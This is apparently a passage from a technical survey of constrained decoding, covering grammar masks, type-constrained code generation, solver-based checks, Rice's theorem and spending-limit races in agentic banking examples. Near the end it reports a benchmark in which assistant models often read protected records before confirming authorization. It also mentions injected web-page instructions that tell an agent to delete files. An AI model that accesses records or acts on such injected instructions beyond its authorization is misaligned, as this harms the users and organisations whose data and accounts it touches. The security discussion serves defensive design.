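| Task and model size | Most probable token | Beam search | After GrammarRL |
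|---|---|---|---|
| Sign labels, 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Sign labels, 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Sign labels, 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts, 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts, 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Abstracts, 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names, 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names, 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| Names, 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

The average gain over always taking the most probable token was 9.8 points, but beam search without training was better at finding names. Both scores are necessary, because the 8B model's result on names fell from 75.2 to 59.7 when training used only the reconstruction score.

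For the smallest model, the comparison also included sampling methods that generate about ten times as much text per request. GrammarRL clearly beat these samplers on sign labels, where none of them improved much on plain masking. It roughly matched the best of them on names, but one of them did better on abstracts (44.2 against 40.0). Correcting the sampling can't help much if the model itself ranks valid texts poorly, whereas training can change that ranking. But each new grammar needs another round of training, which makes GrammarRL unsuitable for tool lists that change with every request.

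### When the checker blocks correct programs

Masking distorts the output even when the checker is sound and complete. A checker that also blocks valid tokens can do much more damage. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) compares six models of 2 to 34 billion parameters with and without a decoder that enforces the syntax and types of the programming language TypeScript. The comparison uses two sets of standard programming problems and three temperatures, with ten runs per setting.

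The unconstrained models solved more problems in every setting, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two. At the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one problem set without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Some constrained runs hit a limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds, but only 3.5% of the Qwen runs did, so the limit explains only part of the gap.

The main cause was that the checker supports only part of TypeScript. For example, TypeScript lets a program call a function that is defined further down, but the checker does not. In one problem, the smallest model began a call to isPalindrome, which it had not yet defined, and the checker blocked the name after "is". Only a built-in function could complete the name, so the model wrote isNaN, which tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In total, the checker rejected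 982 of the 4,231 compilable programs that this model had written without constraints.

Like the token a in the earlier example, the prefix "is" was probable and viable, but most of the model's probability after it was on blocked continuations. A decoder that took h into account would have been less likely to start the name that way. It still could not have produced the program with isPalindrome, because the conditional distribution gives every blocked text zero probability.

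Biagiola and colleagues tested this explanation on TOML, a simple configuration file format for which a complete syntax checker is easy to write. They then removed one feature at a time from the grammar. The table shows the share of 100 tasks, each run ten times, in which the output matched the reference exactly.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space allowed before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
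| Gemma 2, 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model most, since it had made the most syntax errors. When the grammar forbade one optional space, which has no effect on what a TOML file means, 97% of the strongest model's runs ended in a timeout or at the token limit. Forbidding comments made almost no difference. A JSON grammar that fixes the spacing or the order of fields could cause similar failures if the model usually writes them another way.

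Training can reduce the mismatch. When Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-32B for programs that the TypeScript checker accepts, the model's constrained result rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without constraints.

### Fixed formats and reasoning

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps first. A schema can prevent this by putting the "answer" field first. The mask then forces the model to answer before it has written any reasoning, and a later "reasoning" field can only justify that answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites this mechanism in its summary of a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, which found that strict formats reduced reasoning performance by 10% to 30%.

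Asking for a format may also lower accuracy before any mask applies. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects by giving models the same prompt with and without a mask. It tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems, with answers requested in four formats, including JSON and XML. For the six models with downloadable weights, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. For three of the four commercial models, the request alone did not lower average accuracy. But one of these, GPT-5.4-nano, scored 59 points lower on mathematics when the service enforced an XML grammar, and no lower when it enforced JSON.

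The newer *Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) divides the accuracy loss differently between the request for JSON and the mask. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. The mask lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Three models are too few to overturn the earlier result, but they show that an average is a poor guide to the effect on a particular model. Developers have to measure the effect with the model, prompt and schema that their application will use.

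Difficulty matters as well. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked four models for JSON without enforcing it. On school mathematics the effect was at most 4 points either way. On competition problems, some models lost far more:

| Model | Free reasoning | JSON throughout | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
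| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Fan attributes the losses to models near their limits having to reason and format at once. Much of Haiku's loss came from answers that ran out of tokens, but GPT-4o-mini's loss remained even with four times the token budget. The schema was also unusually demanding, with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku on a broader set of mathematics problems, so JSON alone cannot explain the drop.

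Forced tool calls reduced accuracy the most. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems with free reasoning but only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a tool call, because it then wrote only the arguments, without any reasoning. Stronger models can also lose some accuracy. On a harder competition, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

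The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the format afterwards. The system can delay the mask until the reasoning is complete, the grammar can allow free text before the answer, or a second request can convert a finished answer into JSON. Lee and colleagues report that separating the two steps recovers most of the lost accuracy. For writing tasks in LaTeX, a format for typeset documents, a second request reduced Qwen3-32B's loss in quality from 6.8 points to 0.5, while hidden reasoning before a single formatted reply left a loss of 8.4.

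### When the format has no place for "unknown"

Letting the model reason before it answers doesn't help if the format has no way to express its conclusion. Suppose a schema requires a customer's country and allows only Germany, France and Italy, but the source text doesn't mention a country. Without a mask, the model might give 94% to "unknown", 4% to Germany and 2% to France. The mask blocks "unknown", and renormalisation raises Germany to 67% and France to 33%. The database then contains a country to which the model originally gave a probability of at most 4%.

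Sampling from the conditional distribution would give the same result, because no valid text contains "unknown". The same problem arises when a customer asks for more than the bank's limit of 500 euros and the grammar allows only transfers.

The probabilities after masking also hide the problem, since 67% looks like reasonable confidence. Tuccio and colleagues score texts with the unmasked model because renormalisation can give a high probability to a text that was unlikely at every step under that model. A decoder could record how much probability the mask removed and flag the affected fields for review. This would be a rough signal, because the mask also removes a lot of probability when the model would otherwise have written the same answer in another form.

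A more direct solution is to make "unknown" a valid value. In JSON Schema, the field can allow null as well as the three countries. The bank's grammar can include a clarifying question, which the assistant needs if the customer has saved two recipients called Anna. The grammar also needs to allow refusals. If it accepts only a transfer request, the mask blocks the first word of any refusal, even if the model gives that word nearly all of the probability.

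The prompt should also describe these options. Lee and colleagues left out tests that used a mask without describing the format in the prompt, because the output was incoherent. Even when the prompt and grammar both include such an option, the model may not choose it. The small models, for example, chose a tool although "None" was available.

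## Meaning-related rules that can be checked during generation

Some rules about meaning depend only on the text and on a specification that stays fixed while the model writes. For example, a program has to declare a variable before using it, a function needs arguments of the right types, the payments in a list have to add up to the stated total, and no divisor may be zero. A context-free parser generally cannot check such rules, but another program often can. The bank's third rule, that "confirm" repeats "to", belongs to this group. The fourth does not, because it depends on the customer's balance, which is not in the text.

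In generated code, violations of these rules cause far more errors than syntax mistakes do. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025), six models wrote TypeScript programs, and on average 94% of the compilation errors came from failed type checks and 6% from syntax.

### One completion must meet both conditions

To enforce such a rule, a checker needs a stricter definition of a viable prefix:

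viable(w) if and only if, for some token sequence u, detok(wu) ∈ L(G) and detok(wu) satisfies the rule

Suppose the bank's assistant can also send several payments at once. The text states the total first, the grammar allows one or two payments of 1 to 200 euros each, and the rule requires the payments to add up to the total. The model has written the following:

```
{"total": 300, "payments": [
```

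The first payment must be at least 100 euros, because the second cannot exceed 200. The mask therefore allows only 1 or 2 as the first digit. If the model writes 200 for the first payment, the second can only be 100.

The mask should also prevent a total of 500. A list of two payments would fit the grammar, and a list of three could add up to 500, but no list does both. Checking the grammar and the sum separately would wrongly allow this total, because each check would find a completion.

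Ordinary compilers and validators cannot compute this mask because they check finished texts. *ChopChop* gives the example of `1 + myString`. A compiler may report a type error here, but the text is still a viable prefix because `.length` could follow, making the second operand a number.

For some rules, as for controlled grammars with appearance checking, no general method can decide whether an unfinished text has a valid completion. Working systems therefore support only part of a language, block some unfinished texts that have a valid completion, or allow some that have none.

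### A symbol table in an attribute grammar

Donald Knuth introduced attribute grammars in 1968 to connect a program's syntax with its meaning. An attribute is a value attached to a node of the derivation tree, and each production has rules for computing the attributes of its nodes. Synthesised attributes pass information up the tree, and inherited attributes pass it down.

*AGDecode* uses a small language of declarations as an example. P stands for a program, S for a declaration, T for a declared type and E for an expression. Each expression has a synthesised attribute for its type and inherits a symbol table, which lists the names declared so far and their types.

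| Production | Rule for the attributes |
|---|---|
| E → number or quoted string | The type is Int, Float or String |
| E → name | Look up the type in the symbol table; if the name is missing, the result is Invalid |
| E → E + E | Int + Int gives Int, other sums of numbers give Float, and anything else gives Invalid |
| S → T name = E | If the name is new and E has the declared type, add the name to the table; otherwise the result is Invalid |
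| P → S P | The remaining program inherits the table that S produced |
| P → S | The table that S produced is the final table |

A program is valid if its final symbol table is not Invalid. Take these two declarations:

```
int a = 2
float b = a + 0.5
```

The first adds a, with type Int, to the empty table. In the second, the lookup returns Int for a, and adding the Float 0.5 gives Float, which matches the declared type. The table is now {a: Int, b: Float}.

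The next table shows several ways to start a third declaration. The grammar alone would allow all of them.

| Unfinished line | Viable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `int a` | yes | The name can still grow into a new one, such as ab, but an equals sign cannot follow yet |
| `int c = c` | no | The table does not contain c until its declaration is complete |
| `int c = b` | no | b is a Float, and no addition turns a Float into an Int |
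| `float c = a` | yes | a is an Int, but adding 0.5 would give a Float |
| `str c = a` | no | No addition gives a String |
| `str c = "a` | yes | A quoted string has the declared type |

The line `float c = a` can still be completed into a valid declaration but isn't valid yet, so the mask has to allow a plus sign and prevent the declaration from ending there. A checker that only compared the expression's current type with the declared type would wrongly block `a`.

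### Tracking names and types as the model writes

The decoder that Mündler and colleagues built reads the text with an automaton that also records the declared names, their types and the type that the current expression needs. Their main example is an unfinished TypeScript function:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

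In the unfinished call `parseInt(num`, the variable `num` is a number, but `parseInt` takes a string. Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. A grammar would allow this continuation, as well as `()`, which calls a number as if it were a function, and `ber`, which turns `num` into the undeclared name `number`. The type-constrained decoder blocks all three and allows `.toString()`, which converts `num` to a string.

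To find that continuation, the decoder searches a graph whose points are types and whose links are operations. From the type number, `.toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling this function leads to the type string. Some operations produce ever more complicated function types, so the search could continue forever. The decoder therefore skips complicated types that are unlikely to help. It is sound, because every path it finds corresponds to real code, but not complete, because it can miss a path and block a viable prefix.

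Mündler and colleagues proved soundness for a small typed language, then extended their decoder to a large part of TypeScript. They checked the extension with about 400 tests and frequent comparisons with the official compiler. The decoder reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP, two sets of programming problems. Eliminating every syntax error would have reduced them by only 9.0% and 4.8%.

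The number of correct solutions grew much less, by 3.5% on average. Qwen2.5 32B, for example, went from 79.6% to 81.8% on HumanEval. The test design also favoured the decoder, because it used constrained output only when the model's unconstrained program had failed to compile, so the constraint could not break a program that was already correct. When Biagiola and colleagues compared fully constrained runs with unconstrained ones, they found that type constraints lowered the number of correct solutions.

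Most of the remaining errors were incomplete programs. In one case, CodeLlama tried to use `.sort` on a number. The decoder blocked this, so the model wrote `.toString` instead and then kept adding string operations until it reached the generation limit.

The decoder draws one token, tests it, and draws again if the test fails. This gives the same probabilities as masking the whole vocabulary. In a test with the smallest model, the first token drawn passed 99.4% of the time. Checking every token in the vocabulary exceeded the five-minute limit on every problem. Testing one token at a time increased median generation time by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

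A simpler programming language can avoid the blocked programs. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) introduces sLua, a strictly typed version of the scripting language Lua. The decoder uses a separate small grammar for each construct, such as a string expression, and fills in the names and types currently available, much as GPROJ does. If several constructs could come next, it keeps a parser for each and drops those that the following text rules out.

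At each step, these parsers produce a regular expression for the next piece of text. The expression for a whole number includes the symbol after the number, such as a closing bracket. That symbol shows whether 12 is complete or the start of 123, which is necessary because models almost never generate an end-of-text token in the middle of a program.

According to Li and colleagues, the decoder can produce every correct sLua program. They also claim that every script terminates and runs without errors if it uses only certain language features and a carefully designed set of functions. They used this approach to generate new mechanics for a video game, where no programmer reviews the code before it runs. For an unrestricted language, no checker could guarantee that programs terminate and run without errors without also blocking some correct ones.

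### Representing every possible completion

The type-constrained decoder handles one kind of rule, and its type checks are closely tied to how it parses the text. ChopChop separates rule checking from parsing. Its user supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, which are functions that take a set of syntax trees and remove those that break a rule.

*ChopChop* illustrates the method with sums of odd numbers whose total must be even. After the model has written 1+2, the decoder proceeds as follows:

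1. It splits the text into numbers and plus signs. The 2 could be a complete number or the beginning of a longer one, so it keeps both readings.
2. It builds the set of all syntax trees that could result. The set is infinite, but a finite structure can represent it by referring back to itself: a sum is either a number or a sum plus a number.
3. The first pruner keeps only odd numbers. It removes the reading in which 2 is complete and requires longer numbers to end in 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9.
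4. The second pruner keeps only even totals. A sum of two parts is even if both parts are even or both are odd.
5. The decoder checks whether any tree is left.

The prefix 1+2 is viable because the text could still become 1+221, which leaves a possible tree. The decoder blocks a plus sign directly after the 2, because that would make 2 a complete number.

The method is exact for this example but cannot be exact for types, because the finite structures that ChopChop uses cannot represent the exact set of well-typed programs. The TypeScript pruner therefore keeps every well-typed program but also some ill-typed ones. For example, it does not check a function's arguments until the model has finished writing the function's name. The pruner is complete but not sound, the reverse of the checker by Mündler and colleagues. The decoder checks every finished program against the rule before returning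 it, so a missed error can lead to a dead end but not to an invalid output.

The tests used three models with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters at five temperatures. In the first task, the models had to rewrite 10 short programs in a toy language without changing what the programs computed. In the second, they had to write 72 TypeScript functions. The table adds up the results for all models and temperatures. For the rewriting task, it uses the version of the prompt that asked the models to mark where their code began and ended.

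| Method | Equivalent programs | TypeScript programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26 of 150 (17%) | 781 of 1,080 (72%) |
| Grammar only | 39 of 150 (26%) | 651 of 1,080 (60%) |
| ChopChop | 124 of 150 (83%) | 932 of 1,080 (86%) |
| Type-constrained decoding | – | 1,035 of 1,080 (96%) |

The grammar alone made TypeScript results worse, probably because it covers only a small part of the language and blocks programs that would compile. Type-constrained decoding did better than ChopChop because it supports more of TypeScript. The tests did not measure whether the TypeScript functions solved their tasks.

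The toy language's permissive grammar achieves little on its own. It treats adjacent words as a function and its arguments, so one model's sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version" counted as a valid program. The equivalence rule excludes such sentences because they use names that the original program does not contain.

Generation can still fail even with a sound and complete checker. In one TypeScript program from the grammar-only runs, the model declared a variable as constant and later reassigned it. The declaration is valid, so a type checker can only block the later assignment. By then the model has usually committed to its approach, and after the block it often fills the rest of the text with whitespace or comments.

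Checking added between 49 and 564 milliseconds per token, depending on the model, task and temperature. CodeLlama-13B took 81 milliseconds per token without constraints, so the checks could more than double the generation time.

### Conditions on the tree, and a search for the right text

*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2025) comes closest to a decoder for the languages that motivated controlled grammars. It uses answer set grammars, which add logical conditions to context-free productions. The grammar for aⁿbⁿcⁿ has one nonterminal for each block of letters. Every production that adds a letter also adds one to the block's size, and a condition on the top production rules out trees in which the three sizes differ. Without the conditions, the blocks could have any lengths. A matrix grammar for the same language instead makes the blocks grow together.

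The conditions can also refer to background facts. In the planning problem Blocksworld, a robot hand has to move blocks into a given arrangement. The grammar describes lists of actions, the facts describe the starting position, and the conditions require, for example, that the hand be empty before it picks up a block. At each step, a logic solver checks which tokens can extend at least one partial tree without breaking a condition.

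A partial tree that breaks no condition may still have no valid completion. In a Sudoku, the digits entered so far can obey every rule even though the puzzle can no longer be solved. So the solver must consider whole completions for the guarantee to hold. Albinhassan and colleagues state that the solver examines all feasible extensions and argue that every finished text is therefore valid.

Validity is only part of the task. Picking up a block and putting it down again is allowed but achieves nothing. SEM-CTRL therefore adds Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations, scores the finished texts by their distance from the goal, and returns to the most promising branches. A test on 50 Blocksworld problems separated the two effects. The table shows the share of problems that each method solved:

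| Method | Llama, 1B parameters | Llama, 70B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, most probable token | 0% | 30% |
| Grammar and conditions, most probable token | 6% | 40% |
| Grammar and conditions, best of many samples | 56% | 90% |
| Grammar and conditions, tree search | 76% | 98% |

With the conditions enforced, every plan was valid, but the small model reached the goal in only 6% of cases when it could try only one plan. On the full set of 600 problems, SEM-CTRL solved 74.0% with the small model and 96.8% with the large one. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini solved 98.5% without constraints. The comparison is uneven because the search could measure how close each plan came to the goal, while the reasoning models had no such feedback.

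The models handled syntax alone much more easily than the conditions. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the copy language, and a similar language with four blocks, the unconstrained 70-billion-parameter model fitted the context-free part of the grammar 99% of the time but met all the conditions only 39%. SEM-CTRL was always correct on these languages, but its checks took an average of 123 seconds per text, compared with 36 seconds on Blocksworld. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially.

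### Leaving the missing parts to a solver

AGDecode applies attribute grammars to unfinished syntax trees. In the symbol-table example, the text `str c =` has a hole where the expression will go. The hole's type is still open, but the final symbol table is valid only if that type is String. AGDecode translates the grammar's rules into logical conditions and passes them to Z3, a widely used solver for such conditions. Z3 searches for a way to fill the holes that leaves the final table valid.

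An expression can contain further expressions, so a hole can be filled in infinitely many ways. AGDecode represents these with recursive rules instead of listing them. For example, under one rule, a sum can be a Float if its left part can be an Int and its right part a Float. Once the model writes a quotation mark after `str c =`, only the production for a quoted string still works.

A solver can also reason about the values of variables and the conditions under which code runs. *AGDecode* gives this unfinished C program as an example:

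```
void foo(int num) { int *x = malloc(sizeof(int)); *x = 16 / num;
```

The program allocates memory with `malloc`, which returns a null pointer if it fails, and writes to it without checking for null. It also divides by `num`, which may be zero. No later code can fix either mistake. Both operations would be safe if the program had first returned whenever `x` was null or `num` was zero, and the solver can take such checks into account.

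The tests covered three rules for C: no use of null pointers, no division by zero and no use of variables without a value. CodeLlama-13B wrote programs for 77 tasks, chosen from a set of 161 because they involved memory and no floating-point numbers. Each Z3 query could run for up to 5 seconds.

| Temperature | Queries | Invalid | Valid | Timed out | Median time, invalid | Median time, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
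| 0.3 | 3,911 | 46.1% | 30.6% | 23.3% | 0.001 s | 1.806 s |
| 0.5 | 3,602 | 43.9% | 30.8% | 25.4% | 0.002 s | 1.950 s |
| 0.7 | 4,291 | 38.9% | 39.4% | 21.7% | 0.001 s | 1.124 s |

Z3 usually rejected an invalid token within milliseconds but typically took more than a second to confirm a valid one. The time depended less on the program's length than on what the model was in the middle of writing. After `list[i`, for example, the index could still become any expression that begins with `i`, and unfinished expressions like this caused most of the timeouts. The query is simple again once the statement is complete, so checking at the end of each statement would be more practical than checking every token.

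The paper counts the solver queries the checks required, but does not report how many of the 77 programs were finished or obeyed all three rules. Its results therefore don't show how much safer the checks made the code.

A few examples suggest that the checks work as intended. One program began with `assert(arr)`, which stops the program if the pointer `arr` is null, and later accessed the array with `arr[`. When the researchers removed the assertion, the decoder blocked the opening bracket. The model could often recover by writing a comparison such as `arr == NULL` instead. It almost never recovered after starting with an asterisk, as in `*arr`, because only an already safe pointer could follow.

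### When the solver returns "unknown"

A solver can report that a valid completion exists, that none exists, or that it could not determine which, for example because it ran out of time. In the last case, the decoder still has to allow or block the token.

If the decoder blocks a token when the solver times out, it is sound, because every token it allows has a confirmed completion. But it also blocks valid programs that the solver could not confirm in time. In the tests, this would have affected roughly a quarter of all queries. Blocking valid tokens can also lead the model to a wrong program, as in the isPalindrome example. If the solver times out on every possible next token, the decoder cannot continue.

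If the decoder allows a token whose check timed out, it excludes no valid program, but the text may already have no valid completion. *AGDecode* tested only this option. The check had timed out for 35% to 45% of the allowed tokens, depending on the temperature, so the model often continued from text that had not been confirmed to have a valid completion.

A later query can make up for this because it covers the whole text so far. If the solver then finds a valid completion, all the earlier tokens are safe as well. If it finds that none exists, any token since the last confirmed one could be the cause. The decoder would have to go back and try alternatives, but the tested version could not backtrack, so it could only continue a text that had no valid completion.

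A decoder can also allow uncertain tokens and return only finished programs that the solver confirms, much like the final check for controlled grammars. The query is often easier for a finished program because it has no holes. But C programs can contain loops, so the solver may still return "unknown", and the decoder must then discard a program that may be correct. More computing time reduces these cases but cannot eliminate them, because no solver can decide every question about what a program does.

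### What each soundness claim covers

The systems differ in which mistakes they can make during generation and in what they guarantee about the finished text. In the table, a dead end is a prefix that the decoder allows even though it has no valid completion.

| System and rule | Can block viable text? | Can allow dead ends? | What holds for a finished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-constrained decoding | yes | no | Correct types, proved for a small core language |
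| sLua decoder | no, according to its authors | no | Correct names and types; no runtime errors if the language and its functions are restricted |
| ChopChop, equivalence | no | no | Same result as the original under a fixed list of rewriting rules |
| ChopChop, types | no | yes | Passes the final type check |
| SEM-CTRL | no | no, if the solver considers whole completions | Meets the grammar's conditions, given its background facts |
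| AGDecode, blocking on "unknown" | yes | no | Obeys the three C rules as the grammar states them |
| AGDecode, allowing on "unknown" | no | yes | Obeys them only if the solver confirms the finished text |

"Soundness" means something different for AGDecode than for the other systems. By AGDecode's soundness theorem, if the solver finds no valid completion, none exists, so the decoder never wrongly blocks a token. This is completeness in the terms used for the other systems. AGDecode is also sound in their sense, but only with an ideal solver that never returns "unknown" or a decoder that blocks every uncertain token.

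These guarantees cover only what is in the specification. AGDecode's rules for C do not fully model memory, so a program can satisfy all three and still write past the end of an array. ChopChop's rewriting rules cover arithmetic but not what individual named functions do, so it can block a program that is equivalent. A Blocksworld plan that meets every condition still fails if the background facts give the wrong position for a block.

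## Rules that no check of the text can settle

The checkers in the previous section need only the text and a fixed specification. Some rules about meaning cannot be checked this way, for different reasons. The text of a program determines what the program will do, but no general method can work it out. The bank's fourth rule, that the amount does not exceed the balance, depends on a number outside the text. The fifth, that the recipient is the one the user meant, depends on the user's intention, which may not be recorded anywhere.

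### What a program in the output will do

Suppose the bank lets its assistant write short programs that calculate how much a customer should move into savings. The bank wants to check in advance that a program can never return more than 500 euros. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no such check can work for all programs. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what the program computes, not on how it is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) lists memory safety and program equivalence among the properties the theorem covers.

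The proof shows that such a check would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program a ever finishes on a given input i. No program can answer this for every a and i. If one could, a programmer could write a program that asks for the prediction about itself and then does the opposite. Now take this program:

```
t(n):
  run a on i and ignore the result
  return 501
```

If `a` halts on `i`, `t` returns 501 for every `n`. If `a` runs forever, `t` never returns anything. So `t` can return more than 500 exactly when `a` halts on `i`, and a program that could check the limit for `t` could also decide whether `a` halts on `i`. The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property. If programs that never return anything lack the property, the proof replaces the last line of `t` with a program that has it. If they have it, the proof uses the opposite property.

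The theorem does not rule out checks on how a program is written, such as whether it contains a call to the transfer tool. The bank can also restrict the language. If programs cannot loop and may only add, subtract and compare whole numbers from a fixed range, every program finishes and a checker can try every input. The claim that scripts from the sLua decoder terminate relies on restrictions of this kind.

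For an unrestricted language, a checker can be right about every program it accepts if it may reject some harmless ones. For example, it could assume that either branch of every condition might run. It would then reject a program that returns 501 only if the square of a whole number is negative, which never happens. A decoder that blocks a token when its solver returns "unknown" makes the same compromise.

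A programmer can also supply a proof that a program is safe. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding one is hard. Necula introduced this idea in 1997 as proof-carrying code. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies it to tool calls. Its system, PC2, uses a contract and a model of the tool to work out what each call must satisfy, and it runs the call only if the agent supplies a valid proof. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent has a budget of 2,000 euros. It may book in any order, but it must prove that each booking, including fees, keeps the total within the budget. PC2 blocks even a harmless call if the agent cannot find a proof. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents find the proofs in time.

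*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* reports that the best reasoning models come close to specialised analysers at predicting whether programs terminate, but are much weaker at constructing valid proofs.

### A balance that can change

If the customer has 350 euros and nothing else can use the account until the transfer is complete, Rule 4 requires a whole number from 1 to 350. The mask then works like the one for the limit of 500, except that the bank has to put the current balance into the grammar for each request.

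Now suppose other payments can go through before the bank's program carries out a transfer. The assistant writes a transfer of 300 euros while the balance is 350, and a card payment of 100 euros then reduces the balance to 250. The text met the rule when the model wrote it but breaks the rule when the program acts on it. No mask can prevent this, because the decoder has finished before the card payment happens. Checking the text again after generation leaves less time for the balance to change, but it can still change between that check and the transfer.

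Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. In 56 of them, one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumes that it has not changed. In one test, merging each such pair of calls into one tool cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds, which is still long enough for another payment to go through.

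To enforce a spending limit, the system that holds the balance has to check it and book the transfer in one indivisible step. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits when two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Both checks run while the total is still 9, so both transfers are allowed and the team ends up spending 11. In a test with 256 competing transfers and room for 50, checking and booking in separate steps let through about 80. The paper's system, MasuGate, let through exactly 50, and so did an ordinary database transaction written for this one rule. The test used scripted requests instead of a language model, but the fault does not depend on who wrote the requests.

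*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. With a budget of 10, two agents can each spend 6 and pass their own checks. Possible remedies are a common ledger that checks the total at the moment of spending, or a fixed quota for each agent.

A quota or reservation would also make a mask useful again. If the bank sets aside 350 euros for the customer's request, no card payment can use that money. The limit is then fixed and the mask is sufficient while the reservation lasts, but the customer cannot spend the money on anything else during that time.

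### Accounts, permissions and true statements

Checking the text also can't settle whether an account exists. The bank can list its accounts in the grammar, but the recipient may close theirs before the transfer arrives.

Whether a user may make a request often depends on company records. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks, each in two versions. The user's request is the same in both versions of nearly every task, but the records authorise it in only one. For example, an assistant may pay an invoice to a new recipient only if the company has verified that recipient. A model passes a task if it completes the authorised version and does no harm in the other. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the tasks.

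In 78.3% of violations, the model read a protected record before establishing that it was allowed to. Only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after it had gathered enough evidence. On 12 tasks from a separate set, telling four models which checks to perform raised their success rates from 30.6–86.1% to 97.2–100%, so they could usually apply a rule once they knew what to look up. To guarantee compliance, however, the system that holds the records has to refuse unauthorised requests.

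A grammar also cannot ensure that statements are true. If it allows "Your invoice is paid", it normally allows "Your invoice is unpaid" too. A program can check the sentence against the bank's records, which guarantees that the two agree but not that the records are correct. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that checks of claims about the open world can at best confirm a claim against independent evidence, and cannot show that nothing relevant is missing.

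### One text, two situations

Suppose the customer has saved two recipients called Anna: her sister, whose account is ACC-4471, and her landlord, whose account is ACC-2093. The customer types "Send 200 euros to Anna", and the assistant writes a transfer to ACC-4471. This is right only if she means her sister, but the bank's records may be the same whichever Anna she means.

Suppose the output x should be accepted if the customer means her sister and rejected if she means her landlord. A check f that reads only x gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Accepting at random does not help, because a check that accepts x with probability q is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first case and q in the second, and these error rates always add up to 1. This holds however f works, so a better model or more computing time changes nothing. Rice's theorem describes a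 different limit, because the text of a program does determine whether the program is safe.

A check that also reads other information, such as the conversation, can do better only if that information differs between the two situations, as it often does. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) discusses the instruction to delete the file with ID 13. It is legitimate if it comes from a user who is tidying up, and an attack if it comes from a web page that the assistant has read. A system that records the source of each instruction can tell the two apart, even though the wording is the same. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) notes that whether deleting an email is appropriate depends on its content, the user's purpose, and whether the account is for work or private use. Some of this may be on record, but for the two Annas, nothing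 on record helps until the customer says more.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that no check of intention can be definitive. A program can confirm afterwards that a payment stayed within a budget, but nobody can observe what the user had in mind, and the outcome influences any later feedback. Their argument does not rest on Rice's theorem, which concerns well-defined properties, because intention has no formal definition. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic for rule 5, since the customer can say which Anna she meant. It is more convincing for open-ended requests such as finding a suitable flat.

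A payment can also match the customer's intention and still harm her. If a fraudster has persuaded her to pay ACC-4471, the transfer satisfies rule 5, and its text is identical to that of a harmless payment.

### Adding facts to the grammar or asking a second model

One objection is that the bank could write the missing facts into the grammar. If the customer selects her sister from a list, the grammar for that request can allow only ACC-4471 as the recipient, and an exact mask then excludes every other account. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach and defines intent as the content of the user's trusted request, not as a mental state. Its system interprets the request, stores the result on a server and checks each tool call against it.

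Such a system guarantees that the call agrees with the record. But if the program that interpreted the request chose the wrong Anna, or the customer clicked on the wrong line, the decoder will enforce that mistake.

Ciliberto and colleagues set out what it takes for a guarantee about records to hold in the world as well. Besides conditions on the software, PC2 needs two assumptions:

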